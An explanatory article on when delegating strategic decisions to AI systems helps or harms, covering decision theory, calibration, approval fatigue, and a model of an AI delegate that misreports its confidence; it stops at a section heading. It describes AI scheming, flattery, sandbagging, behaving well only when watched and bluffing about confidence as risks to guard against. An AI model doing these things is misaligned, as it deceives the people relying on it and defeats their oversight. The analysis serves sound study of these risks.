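# Delegating strategic decisions to AI systems: when it helps, when it harms, and how overconfident delegation fails

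## What handing a strategic decision to an AI involves

Delegating a strategic decision to an AI system means letting it decide, wholly or largely, an organisation's direction, such as whether a company enters a new market, which supplier a ministry depends on, or where an army keeps its reserves. The person or organisation that hands over the decision is the delegator (economists say "principal"), and the system that makes it is the delegate. Today the delegate is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language, or an agent, a language model that can also take actions such as sending messages or spending money.

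People wanted machines to make business decisions before the technology existed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) recounts a 1943 lunch at Bell Labs at which Alan Turing told Claude Shannon that he wanted to build "just a mediocre brain" rather than a powerful one. It would be something like the president of a telephone company, able to take in facts about prices and answer whether to buy or sell. Eight decades later, Sam Altman asked what it would take for an AI to do his job as chief executive of OpenAI much better than he does.

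*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. These are, roughly, the right to decide, the duty to do it properly, and having to answer for the result. A human deputy usually takes on all three. For example, a board that lets its chief executive choose a merger can dismiss her if the merger fails. An AI system can take over the authority, but it has no job to lose, so the people around it still answer for the outcome, including people who had little say in it. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", where a human is included only to absorb the blame.

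### Why the quality of a strategic decision is hard to check

*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (2018), an essay by the management scholars Michael Leiblein, Jeffrey Reuer and Todd Zenger, defines strategic decisions as those that depend on the organisation's other current decisions, on the decisions of other actors, and on earlier and later decisions. As a working definition, a strategic decision is a choice of overall direction with high stakes, slow or unclear feedback, and often rivals who respond to it. In *What Makes Strategic Decisions Different*, Rosenzweig (2013) reaches a similar view by asking whether the decider can still influence the outcome and whether success means doing well or doing better than somebody else. Unlike a shopper choosing jam, a firm launching a product can influence the outcome and has competitors.

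A coffee-machine maker might enter a neighbouring country at a low price because an AI system recommended it. First-year sales look excellent. In the second year the established local firm cuts its own price and ties up the big retailers, and by the third the newcomer is losing money. The advice may have been bad, or the local firm may have been about to enter the newcomer's home market until it had to defend its own. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stayed at home. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulated business for testing AI agents, includes the same delay between decisions and results. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and mistakes surface later, through departing customers and a damaged reputation.

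The military case is worse, because the opponent is trying to make the decision fail. Suppose a general staff follows an AI system's advice and stations its only armoured reserve behind the northern part of the front. If no attack comes in the north, the staff can't easily tell whether the reserve deterred one or the enemy never intended one. If the enemy attacks in the south, it may have chosen the south because it saw the reserve go north. Rosenzweig borrows a definition of strategy from the economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, "the art of outdoing an adversary" who is attempting the same thing. An adversary who can guess which AI system the staff consults could put the same question to it.

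AI systems first became famous in chess and protein folding. As Csaszar and colleagues point out, those problems have fixed objectives and solutions anyone can check, whereas a strategic judgement can't be tested until long after the choice. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and reversibility among the characteristics that should govern how a delegator hands over a task, and strategic decisions tend to be hard to verify and hard to reverse. When a task is hard to verify, they recommend breaking it into smaller pieces until somebody can check each one. This only partly works for strategic decisions. A competent person can inspect the demand forecast, cost estimate and draft contracts for a market entry, but someone must still judge whether to enter at all, and that depends on how the pieces interact.

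Some strategic decisions also go unrecognised. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *Special Issue Introduction*, describe a taxonomy by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that includes "hidden" decisions, one-off choices that are strategic although nobody labels them so. For example, a company that lets an agent pick its cloud provider may think it has delegated a routine task.

### Adviser, coach, delegate

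Engineers developed a vocabulary for dividing control between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a widely used scale of ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a machine acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by separating four stages of work that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and carrying out the choice. A minister may make a strategic choice herself, but if an AI system gathered all the information and did all the analysis, she is choosing among options that the system framed.

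Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, pick three points on this continuum:

- An **adviser** proposes and the human decides. Most commercial chatbots work like this by default: the system produces an answer, and the user accepts, edits or discards it.
- A **coach** waits for the human to propose something and then criticises it before the human acts. Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode are products of this sort.
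- A **delegate** decides and acts, and the human at most looks on. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is an example.

Full deference goes further. It means relying on AI systems for nearly all decisions in an area, with no working check on them if they turn out to be disloyal.

People can delegate decisions to an AI and still supervise it. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo place supervised delegation between AI as a tool, which performs specific tasks through a fixed interface, and full autonomy, in which a system pursues its own goals for as long as it chooses. A supervised delegate makes decisions without asking at every step, but only within the scope of what people have asked it to do, and they continue to monitor it throughout. Tallinn and Ngo also explain why delegators might gradually give up this supervision. Once a system makes better decisions than its supervisors,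 a competitor that doesn't wait for human approval is faster, as already happens to a limited extent in high-frequency trading.

### How an adviser turns into a delegate

The difference between using an AI system as an adviser and delegating a decision to it is partly formal. If a person always accepts the system's recommendation, the system is making the decision, even if the person is officially responsible for it.

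SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan, and a bank then decides whether to lend. The score is formally only advice, but the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as an automated decision where a bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that too low a score led "in almost all cases" to refusal of the loan.

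A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody is checking, because the advice may be good. A better test is whether the human would catch a bad recommendation, and there is some data on this from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software, and for a long time it asked users by default to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. To test how well people check them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

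These figures need some discounting because the testers had no project of their own at risk and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check. In the same data, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more encouraging, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. A plan is closer to a strategic decision than a single command is, since it comes up less often and sets a direction. So the danger may be greatest when a strategy reaches its human overseer as many small approval requests, none of which looks strategic by itself.

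People can also stop approving each step without giving up oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. To do that, they must still be following the work. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, reasoning that people cannot stay aware of a system passively.

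### What a delegator can overrate

Delegation is overconfident when people hand over a decision because they trust the delegate, or their own ability to check its work, more than the evidence warrants.

Anyone handing a strategic decision to an AI has to ask whether the system is competent at this kind of decision and whether it is loyal, meaning that it is trying to do what the delegator wants. Tallinn and Ngo distinguish the two using a definition from the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI "intent aligned" with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it misunderstands or fails. A system can have either quality without the other. A good track record is decent evidence of competence but weaker evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal system also has good reason to perform well while someone is watching.

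The remaining mistake is to overestimate one's own ability to catch the system's errors. Delegators who concede that the system might be wrong often add that they would notice, but the Claude Code testers show how mistaken that belief can be. An organisation could measure this by copying Anthropic's method and slipping a flawed recommendation in among the real ones. It would have to keep testing, because Tomašev and colleagues expect people who delegate routinely to lose the practice they need to judge the results.

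Overrating one's own vigilance makes the other two mistakes more expensive, since nothing then stops an incompetent or disloyal recommendation on its way to becoming policy. The main ways in which delegation fails look like this:

| Failure | Example | What the delegator overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The system recommends a factory site and overlooks that the river floods. | Competence |
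| Misstated confidence | The system gives a merger a 90% chance of success, though mergers it rates that highly succeed 60% of the time. | Competence |
| Advice shaped by what pleases or pays | The system praises an expansion plan because the chief executive obviously likes it. | Loyalty |
| Scheming | The system steers a ministry towards contracts that make the system hard to replace, and hides the reason. | Loyalty |
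| Many delegators sharing one error | Twelve retailers ask the same model for an underserved town, and all twelve open there. | Their ability to notice errors |

Of the two disloyal cases, reward-seeking assumes less about the system, because it requires no secret plan. Developers train models partly by grading their answers, and a model can learn to produce what the grader likes, which may not be what the delegator needs. Flattery is the most familiar example. In scheming, the system secretly pursues aims the delegator does not share while appearing to serve the delegator. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", though they also cite controlled experiments in which models underperformed on purpose or reasoned about faking compliance.

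The retailers' failure is odd because each AI delegate might look fine in isolation. Each recommendation was sensible on the assumption that nobody else had received it. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few underlying models "cognitive monoculture". This is a problem for a delegator because a rival making the same move looks like confirmation.

### Calibration

An AI adviser's confidence figures are useful only if they match how often it is right. An adviser is calibrated when the claims it makes at 80% confidence turn out true 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. If it makes 50 recommendations at 80% confidence and 40 prove right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 prove right, it is correct 60% of the time and overconfident by 20 percentage points.

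A gap of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose entering a market earns €10 million if the recommendation is right and loses €20 million if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that it is right, the expected result in millions is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. At the stated 80%, the expected gain is €4 million, so a delegator who believes that figure will always enter. At the real 60%, entering loses €2 million on average.

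An adviser can be well calibrated without being skilled. If 60% of all such entries succeed, an adviser that answers "60%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Measuring how often an adviser is right also takes many cases, and strategic decisions are rare. Over five independent decisions, an adviser whose true success rate is 60% has a 34% chance of getting at least four right, which is the result expected from an adviser with a true rate of 80%. The 80% adviser has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right. A company might make five decisions of this size in a decade, so it can hardly tell from its own experience which adviser it has.

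### What each kind of evidence can show

Delegators learn so little from their own results that most knowledge about delegation comes from other sources. Using formal theory, one can work out exactly when delegating a decision helps, given assumptions about the delegate's skill, aims and available options. A delegator needs other evidence to judge whether those assumptions hold for a particular system.

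Experiments on people can establish cause and effect because the researcher randomly assigns the kind of AI help each person gets, but they rarely involve a strategic decision. Rosenzweig complains that decision research has concentrated on choices with fixed options and no rivals, because these are easy to control in a laboratory, and has neglected the choices executives find hardest. Zhu and colleagues include rivals, but in a game where three people trade coloured chips over nine turns.

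Tests can put an AI system through thousands of decisions that no company would risk in practice, but a single run means little. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that about five repetitions are enough for stable results on ordinary question-and-answer tests, and argues that play against opponents needs more because each side's moves depend on the other's. Loyalty is harder to test, because a system that recognises a test may behave well for that reason. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations stay informative about real use only if their designers allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

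Surveys and incident reports come from real organisations with money at stake. But survey respondents describe what they believe they do, and incident reports omit unnoticed failures, which matter most when people have stopped checking. Neither source shows what would have happened if a human had decided.

Arguments about future systems can cover situations nobody can observe yet, such as an AI delegate far more capable than its supervisors. But these arguments are only as reliable as their premises, and by the time anyone can test some of those premises, the delegation may be hard to undo.

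## Decision theory: when delegating is worth the risk

Economists worked out when a boss should let a better-informed subordinate decide long before that subordinate could be an AI system. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A minister who signs whatever her department puts in front of her has formal authority but not real authority.

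### Formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate investigate possible projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. The boss learns the payoffs with probability *q*, and the subordinate with probability *r*. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which on average is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to her. She approves it because picking blindly would be worse.

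Ignoring the cost of investigating, a boss who keeps formal authority expects *qB* + (1 − *q*)*rαB*. If she gives it up, the subordinate follows his own preference when he is informed and her suggestion otherwise, so she expects *rαB* + (1 − *r*)*qB*. The difference is *qr*(1 − *α*)*B*, so the right to overrule has value only when both of them know the payoffs and want different things. If she has no time to investigate, *q* is near zero and formal authority is worth almost nothing to her.

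She might still give up authority deliberately, because a subordinate has more reason to do the research if nobody can overrule him. Suppose *B* is €10 million, *α* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, and the subordinate learns the payoffs half the time if she can overrule him and 90% of the time if she can't. She then earns €5.1 million on average if she keeps authority and €5.7 million if she hands it over.

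This motive mostly disappears with an AI system, which has no obvious reason to study a market less carefully because a human might reject its conclusion. So a delegator loses little by keeping the right to overrule it. But she gains little from that right unless she stays informed enough to use it, and people often delegate to avoid that work. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers had complete formal authority but still let most of the dangerous commands through.

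Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's favourite project is worth something to the boss, which is why it makes sense for her to approve it without reading it. If the subordinate is a disloyal AI system, its favourite project might ruin her.

Instead of delegating, a boss could ask for advice and keep the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. When the boss only asks for advice, a biased adviser exaggerates and the boss discounts what they say, so some information is lost.

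In an invented example, a ministry must set a budget between zero and €100 million and considers every figure equally likely to be right. An expert knows the right figure but always wants €10 million more. If the expert decides, the budget is €10 million too high. If the ministry guesses, it picks €50 million and misses by €25 million on average. If the ministry asks the expert for a figure and then sets the budget itself, it can't rely on the exact answer. The most it can reliably learn is whether the right budget is above or below €30 million, and it then misses by €14.5 million on average. The ministry should therefore let the expert decide, but it should guess if the expert wants €30 million more than the right figure.

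For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to merge, delegating can lose its advantage over asking for advice. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Accept or Reject?* (2014) that the two give the same result if the boss has no information of her own and the expert's bias is small. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That exception matters here because people fear an extreme conflict with a disloyal AI.

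All of this assumes that the boss knows how far the subordinate's interests differ from hers. The ministry knows that the expert wants €10 million extra, but nobody has such a figure for an AI system.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider a delegator who is uncertain about three properties of the delegate: its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its goals match hers), and its reach (the options and situations open to it, which may differ from her own). They ask what she must believe about these properties to hand over every decision (universal delegation) or only decisions of a particular kind (context-specific delegation).

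The smallest example involves only accuracy. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the delegator considers them equally likely. The first option yields 1 in state *a* and −1 in state *b*, and the second does the reverse. Her expected payoff is 0 whichever she chooses.

The delegate shares her goals but has better evidence. It is 80% sure of *a* when the state is *a*, and 90% sure of *b* when the state is *b*. In state *a*, it expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the first option and −0.6 from the second, so it takes the first. In state *b*, it expects −0.8 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so it takes the second. It earns 1 in both states, so delegating is worth 1, compared with 0 for deciding alone.

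The person delegating doesn't need to know what the delegate currently believes, only that its beliefs tend to match the facts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an "anti-expert" who is 80% sure of the wrong state, whichever state is true. Delegating the same decision to the anti-expert would be worth −1.

### Total trust

For universal delegation, the delegate must do at least as well as the delegator on every possible set of options. Dorst and colleagues proved that, when the two share goals and face the same decisions, she should expect this if and only if she totally trusts the delegate. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the delegate expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she expects it to be at least *t* too. In symbols, with E for her own expectation:

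E[*X* | the delegate expects *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*.

One half of the proof is easy. Suppose total trust fails because the delegator expects a certain kind of venture to make only €3 million when the system forecasts a profit of at least €5 million. If the system has to choose between such a venture and €5 million in cash, it takes the venture whenever its forecast exceeds €5 million, and she expects to lose €2 million each time. She would rather make that decision herself, so she isn't willing to delegate every decision. The harder half is showing that if no such gap exists anywhere, there is no decision she would expect to lose by delegating.

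Total trust is different from calibration. If *X* is 1 when a merger succeeds and 0 when it fails, a delegator who totally trusts a system must believe that the mergers it rates at 90% or higher succeed at least 90% of the time. The merger adviser whose 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time fails this test. But an underconfident delegate can pass, as in the two-state example, where it is only 80% or 90% sure of whichever state is true. All this concerns the beliefs the system acts on; whether its reported confidence matches them is a separate problem.

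Total trust is also demanding, because it covers every quantity. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### What happens when values differ

Herrmann and colleagues then let the delegate have goals of its own. They prove that a universal delegator must agree with the delegate in two ways. For any two courses of action, if she would prefer one after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the delegate must prefer it too. She must also consider one event at least as likely as another whenever the delegate considers it more likely.

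Disagreement here is measured against what she would think after learning the delegate's beliefs, so the delegate doesn't disagree with her just because it knows more. They disagree only if their goals differ or she would still reject one of its beliefs.

A single disagreement is enough to make delegating every decision a mistake. Suppose that a ministry would rather build a dam, even knowing everything about the delegate's outlook, while the delegate would rather build a reservoir. There could then be a choice between two options whose results differ only if the delegate has this outlook, in which case one leads to the dam and the other to the reservoir. The delegate would pick the reservoir, and the ministry would have done better by choosing for itself.

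The proof requires that such tailor-made options exist, that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that ties can be broken either way. Real organisations rarely face such options, so the result applies best to a delegator who sets no limits on what the system may be asked to decide.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In another of their examples, a delegator who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The delegate will be either 60% or 40% sure of rain, which is far too cautious, because it always rains when the delegate is 60% sure and never rains when it is 40% sure. She does at least as well by delegating at any price. At 50 cents, for instance, the delegate buys only when it is going to rain, which gains her 25 cents on average, while deciding for herself would gain her nothing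 on average. They would still disagree at 90 cents, because the delegate would refuse the ticket when 60% sure, while she would want it if she knew the delegate was that sure. But she would also have refused it without the delegate, so delegating leaves her no worse off.

Misaligned goals can be harmless for the same reason, as a slightly changed example shows. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it, with an expected gain of 2. Bob learns one of the amounts that is not in the box. But opening it also brings him a private gain of 4 or loss of 3, with equal probability, and he chooses in his own interest.

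With no private stake, Bob would earn Alice 2.33 on average. With one, he earns her 1.92, so she does slightly better by keeping the decision. (Herrmann and colleagues report a wider gap because their score leaves out two of Bob's gains.) If his private gain or loss is less than 1, Bob is still misaligned, but his stake is too small to change any of his choices, so Alice gets the full 2.33. Divergent goals harm a delegator only when they change a decision. Someone who delegates one kind of decision can look for the cases where that would happen, while someone who delegates every decision has to worry about all of them.

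### How reach can reverse the answer

So far we have assumed that the delegate faces the same decisions as the delegator, but an AI system may face different ones. It can negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once, and it can also get into an automated price war that a human manager would not have had time to start. The delegator then has to compare how well she does on the decisions she would face with how well the AI system does on the decisions it would face.

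Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect by giving Alice and Bob identical beliefs and goals. Alice can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She would decline the third, so a box picked at random from the three earns her 0.67 on average. Bob can reach the same three boxes and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, which raises the average to 1.90. Alice should delegate to Bob even though he is no wiser than she is, and the difference is large enough that she should do so even if he charges a modest fee.

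Reach can also make delegation a mistake. In the two-state example, delegating was worth 1. If the delegate's activity brings about a situation in which every option is worth −5 a quarter of the time, delegating is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, so the delegator should choose for herself and expect 0. The delegate is as accurate and loyal as before. Testing it on her usual decisions would not reveal the problem, because the damage comes from situations that she never enters.

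### The break-even chance of disloyalty

A delegator worried about outright disloyalty can calculate how likely it must be before delegating stops being worthwhile. In an invented example, a loyal delegate leaves her 10 units better off than if she had decided herself, and a disloyal one leaves her 990 units worse off. If *p* is the probability of disloyalty, her expected gain from delegating is 10(1 − *p*) − 990*p*, or 10 − 1,000*p*. She breaks even at *p* = 1%.

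| What she believes | What is true | What she does | What she expects | Real average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | Delegates | +5 | −20 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | Delegates | +9 | +2 |
| 2% | 3% | Decides herself | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | Decides herself | 0 | 0 (forgoes 5) |

The delegator underestimates the danger in the first three rows, but this hurts her only in the first. Overconfidence does harm when it puts her estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. In the second row she should still delegate, even though she underestimates the danger by a factor of eight.

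The last row shows that distrust can also lead to a loss, but she can never lose more than 10 by wrongly refusing to delegate. If she wrongly delegates, she loses 20 on average at a true risk of 3%, and 90 at 10%. If a loss of 990 would finish the organisation, she should set her threshold below 1%, because an average over many tries matters little when she gets only one.

She also needs very good evidence to know which side of the threshold she is on. A system that acted disloyally in 1% of its decisions, independently each time, would still have about a 5% chance of making 300 decisions in a row without a disloyal one. A disloyal system that was waiting for its chance would produce the same clean record.

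Some delegators will conclude that they can't put a number on *p*. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) weigh a best case against a worst case instead. In their example, a decision-maker knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not. She gives an AI system a piece of information that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the split relates to their need for treatment.

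In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so she gains 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. She treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population. She can't detect the false report from her records, because the larger group is 60% of the population and two thirds of that is 40%, the figure she already had.

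But she can limit how many patients the AI affects. If she knows that only 25% of patients need treatment and reveals just one trait, shared by 1% of all patients, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1% to receive the wrong treatment. Any report that most of the other 99% need treatment would contradict the 25% rate.

Restricting the AI in this way lowers the stakes but doesn't necessarily make delegating more worthwhile. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, Fudenberg and Liang find that widening the AI's influence raises the best case and lowers the worst case at a constant rate. Similarly, in the invented example, halving the stakes to a gain of 5 and a loss of 495 leaves the break-even point at 1%. To raise it, the delegator needs a safeguard that cuts the loss proportionally more than the gain. If a spending cap reduced the loss to 190 and left the gain at 10, the break-even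 point would rise to 5%, and the delegate with a 3% chance of disloyalty would be worth using.

### How much formal authority an AI strategist needs

These calculations treat the delegator as one person, but in an organisation, managers must carry out the strategy. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models a strategist, human or AI, who can either impose a decision or only recommend one. Managers follow a recommendation with some probability and otherwise do what they think best. The more often they follow it, the less the strategist gains from being able to give orders.

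Gans then supposes that managers readily accept an AI's advice where there is plenty of data to back it, and resist it where the choice rests on judgement. It follows that an AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is best. His two examples are optimising a supply chain and entering a new market:

| Decision | Managers follow the AI | Managers follow a human | Extra value of formal control for the AI | Extra value of formal control for a human |
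|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 85% | 70% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| New market | 40% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The last two columns are fractions of the value of a correct decision, excluding any benefit from better coordination. (The paper prints 0.16 for the final figure, which is an arithmetic error.) Formal control adds twice as much for the AI in the new market as for the AI in the supply chain.

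Gans expects giving an AI formal control to add most when it has a moderate amount of data. With very little data the AI has nothing useful to impose, and with a great deal the managers agree anyway. He suggests giving the AI formal authority under human oversight in this middle range, and leaving judgement-heavy decisions to humans with AI advice.

Gans's argument is logically sound, but its inputs are assumptions. He calls his picture of AI a "caricature" and concedes that the contrast between data-driven machines and intuitive humans is partly unfounded. Language models fit this picture poorly because they can produce a fluent story about a new market as easily as an analysis of delivery times.

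If managers follow a supply-chain system 85% of the time out of habit, the system has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and the firm has delegated the decision without weighing the risk. The managers' agreement looks entirely beneficial because his strategist also wants what is good for the firm.

### How far the assumptions hold

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both delegator and delegate are Bayesian expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent assigns a probability to everything, updates it correctly on new evidence, and always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own estimate. They accept that this assumption rarely holds in practice. An AI system based on neural networks may choose differently depending on context, or prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Herrmann and colleagues defend the assumption as a benchmark, and argue that if universal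 delegation is this demanding with transparent, rational agents, it can only be harder with opaque ones.

This defence works for universal delegation. If a delegate's preferences are circular and the delegator ranks the same options consistently, the delegate must choose against the delegator's preference on at least one pair of options. One such choice is enough to rule out delegating every decision.

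The defence is much weaker for context-specific delegation, where the conclusion is encouraging. Someone who delegates only supplier contracts relies on the system to treat next year's contracts as it treated last year's. If its choices change with the wording of a request, it has no fixed set of goals for the delegator to estimate, and a good record may not predict how it will perform, even within the same narrow field.

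The delegator isn't an ideal Bayesian either. In the break-even example, the decision depends on telling a 0.5% chance of disloyalty from a 3% chance, and few boards could explain how they arrived at such a figure. When the possible loss is a hundred times the gain, it is safer to work out how high a chance of disloyalty would change the decision, then ask whether anyone can rule out a chance that high.

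In the two-state example, the state of the world does not depend on the delegate's choice. In a strategic decision, however, the state may be a competitor's next move. A competitor who could predict the delegate's choice would pick the move that made it wrong, which would lower the value of delegating from 1 to −1.

Herrmann and colleagues simulated learning from experience which decisions to delegate. They used a standard learning rule that tries both delegating and deciding alone, and gradually favours whichever yields higher payoffs. It settled on the right policy when the payoffs didn't vary too much, but it had 1,000 rounds to learn, far more than any company gets with strategic decisions. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

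## Whether a delegate's stated confidence can be relied on

A delegator without a long record to study can ask the system how likely it is to succeed. The answer may be wrong because the system misjudges its own ability, or because it gains from being chosen and reports better odds than it believes. The second problem can arise even if the delegator fully trusts the system's beliefs.

### Cheap talk

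Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts this with the disclosure of verifiable information, where a speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. An AI system's statement that it is 90% sure about a merger is cheap talk, though its record on past forecasts can be verifiable.

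In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an expert who knows something a listener needs to know, but whose interests differ from the listener's. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by behaving differently, the expert in effect reports only which range the truth falls in.

The ministry's expert, who always wants €10 million more than the right budget, shows why. If he says the right figure is below €30 million, the ministry sets the budget at €15 million, the middle of that range. If he says "above", it sets €65 million. Suppose the right figure is exactly €30 million. The expert then wants €40 million, which is €25 million away from either result, so he has no preference between the two messages. If the right figure is lower, he prefers to say "below", and if it is higher, he prefers to say "above", so the ministry can believe either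 message. If the ministry took an exact figure at face value, he would add €10 million to it.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. The expert can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but talking is worthless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

A delegate whose only goal is to be chosen will seek the job whether its chance of success is 90% or 20%. If claiming high confidence gets it the job and brings no later penalty, it will always make that claim, and the delegator learns nothing from it. The delegate's reports can be informative only if it has something to lose, such as its reputation.

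### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, built a model of this situation with an AI system as the delegate. It has two rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The delegate learns its true chance of success on a task, which is either high or low.
2. It reports "high" or "low" to the delegator.
3. The delegator either pays a fee *c* to hand over the task or spends effort worth *e* to do it herself, which always works.
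4. If she delegated, she sees whether the delegate succeeded. If she didn't, she learns nothing about how it would have done.

A completed task is worth *r* to the delegator, but the delegate collects its fee even if it fails. The delegator doesn't know how able the delegate is, meaning how often it gets tasks that suit it, or whether it is honest. An honest delegate always reports the truth, while a "strategic" one, called "fee-seeking" here to avoid confusion with strategic decisions, reports whatever earns the most fees. After each round, the delegator updates her opinion of the delegate by Bayes' rule.

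If the chance of success is *p*, delegating earns her *rp* − *c* on average, and doing the task herself earns *r* − *e*. She should therefore delegate when *p* is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. Suppose a market study is worth 10 to a company, its own staff can do it at a cost of 4, and an AI system charges 1. The threshold is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Doing the study in-house earns 6, while delegating earns an average of 7 at an 80% chance of success and 5 at 60%.

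For a strategic decision, the threshold could be much lower or higher. If a company's own managers judge market entries correctly only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.3 with the same costs. If the managers are always right and a failed delegation costs the company a further 20, the threshold rises to 0.9.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the AI system has a 90% chance of success on half of the market studies and a 20% chance on the rest. The company's average result per study depends on how the system reports and whether the company believes it:

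| The AI system | The company | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | Does every study itself | 6 |
| Reports honestly | Delegates when it hears "high" | 7 |
| Always reports "high" | Believes it | 4.5 |
| Always reports "high" | Knows this and ignores it | 6 |

If a system overstates its confidence, the company can protect itself by ignoring the system, but it still loses the gain of 1 that a system that reported its confidence accurately would have brought.

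Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting by a fee-seeking delegate is never an equilibrium in either round. If the delegator expects honest reports, a failure after "high" doesn't change her opinion of the delegate's honesty, because an honest delegate also fails 10% of the time after reporting "high". A fee-seeking delegate can then report "high" on a task it will probably fail and collect the fee, and she will attribute the failure to bad luck.

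Reputation limits bluffing only when a failure would lower trust in the delegate enough to end the delegation. In the market-study example, if fee-seeking systems always report "high", the company should act on that report only if it is at least 60% sure that the system is honest. A company that starts 95% sure is still 68% sure after one failure, so it keeps delegating, and a fee-seeking system can safely bluff on every hard task. A company that starts 80% sure drops to 31% after one failure and stops delegating.

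The system then has to weigh today's fee against the next one. If it bluffs on a task it has a 20% chance of completing, it wins today's fee but has an 80% chance of losing the next. If today's fee is worth more to the system than 80% of the next one, it bluffs every time. A more patient system bluffs on only some hard tasks. If it stopped entirely, the company would go back to excusing failures, and bluffing would carry no penalty. So a good reputation is weak evidence of honest reporting, since a failure does the least harm to the most trusted delegate.

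A fee-seeking delegate can also benefit from understating its confidence, reporting "low" on a task it expects to get right, but only if the delegator has learned to treat "low" as the better sign. Honest delegates always report "high" on such tasks, so "low" can become the better sign only if fee-seeking delegates outnumber honest ones. Arghal and colleagues found under-reporting only where the delegator puts the chance of honesty below one half, and it always occurred together with over-reporting on hard tasks.

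### Failures that nobody sees

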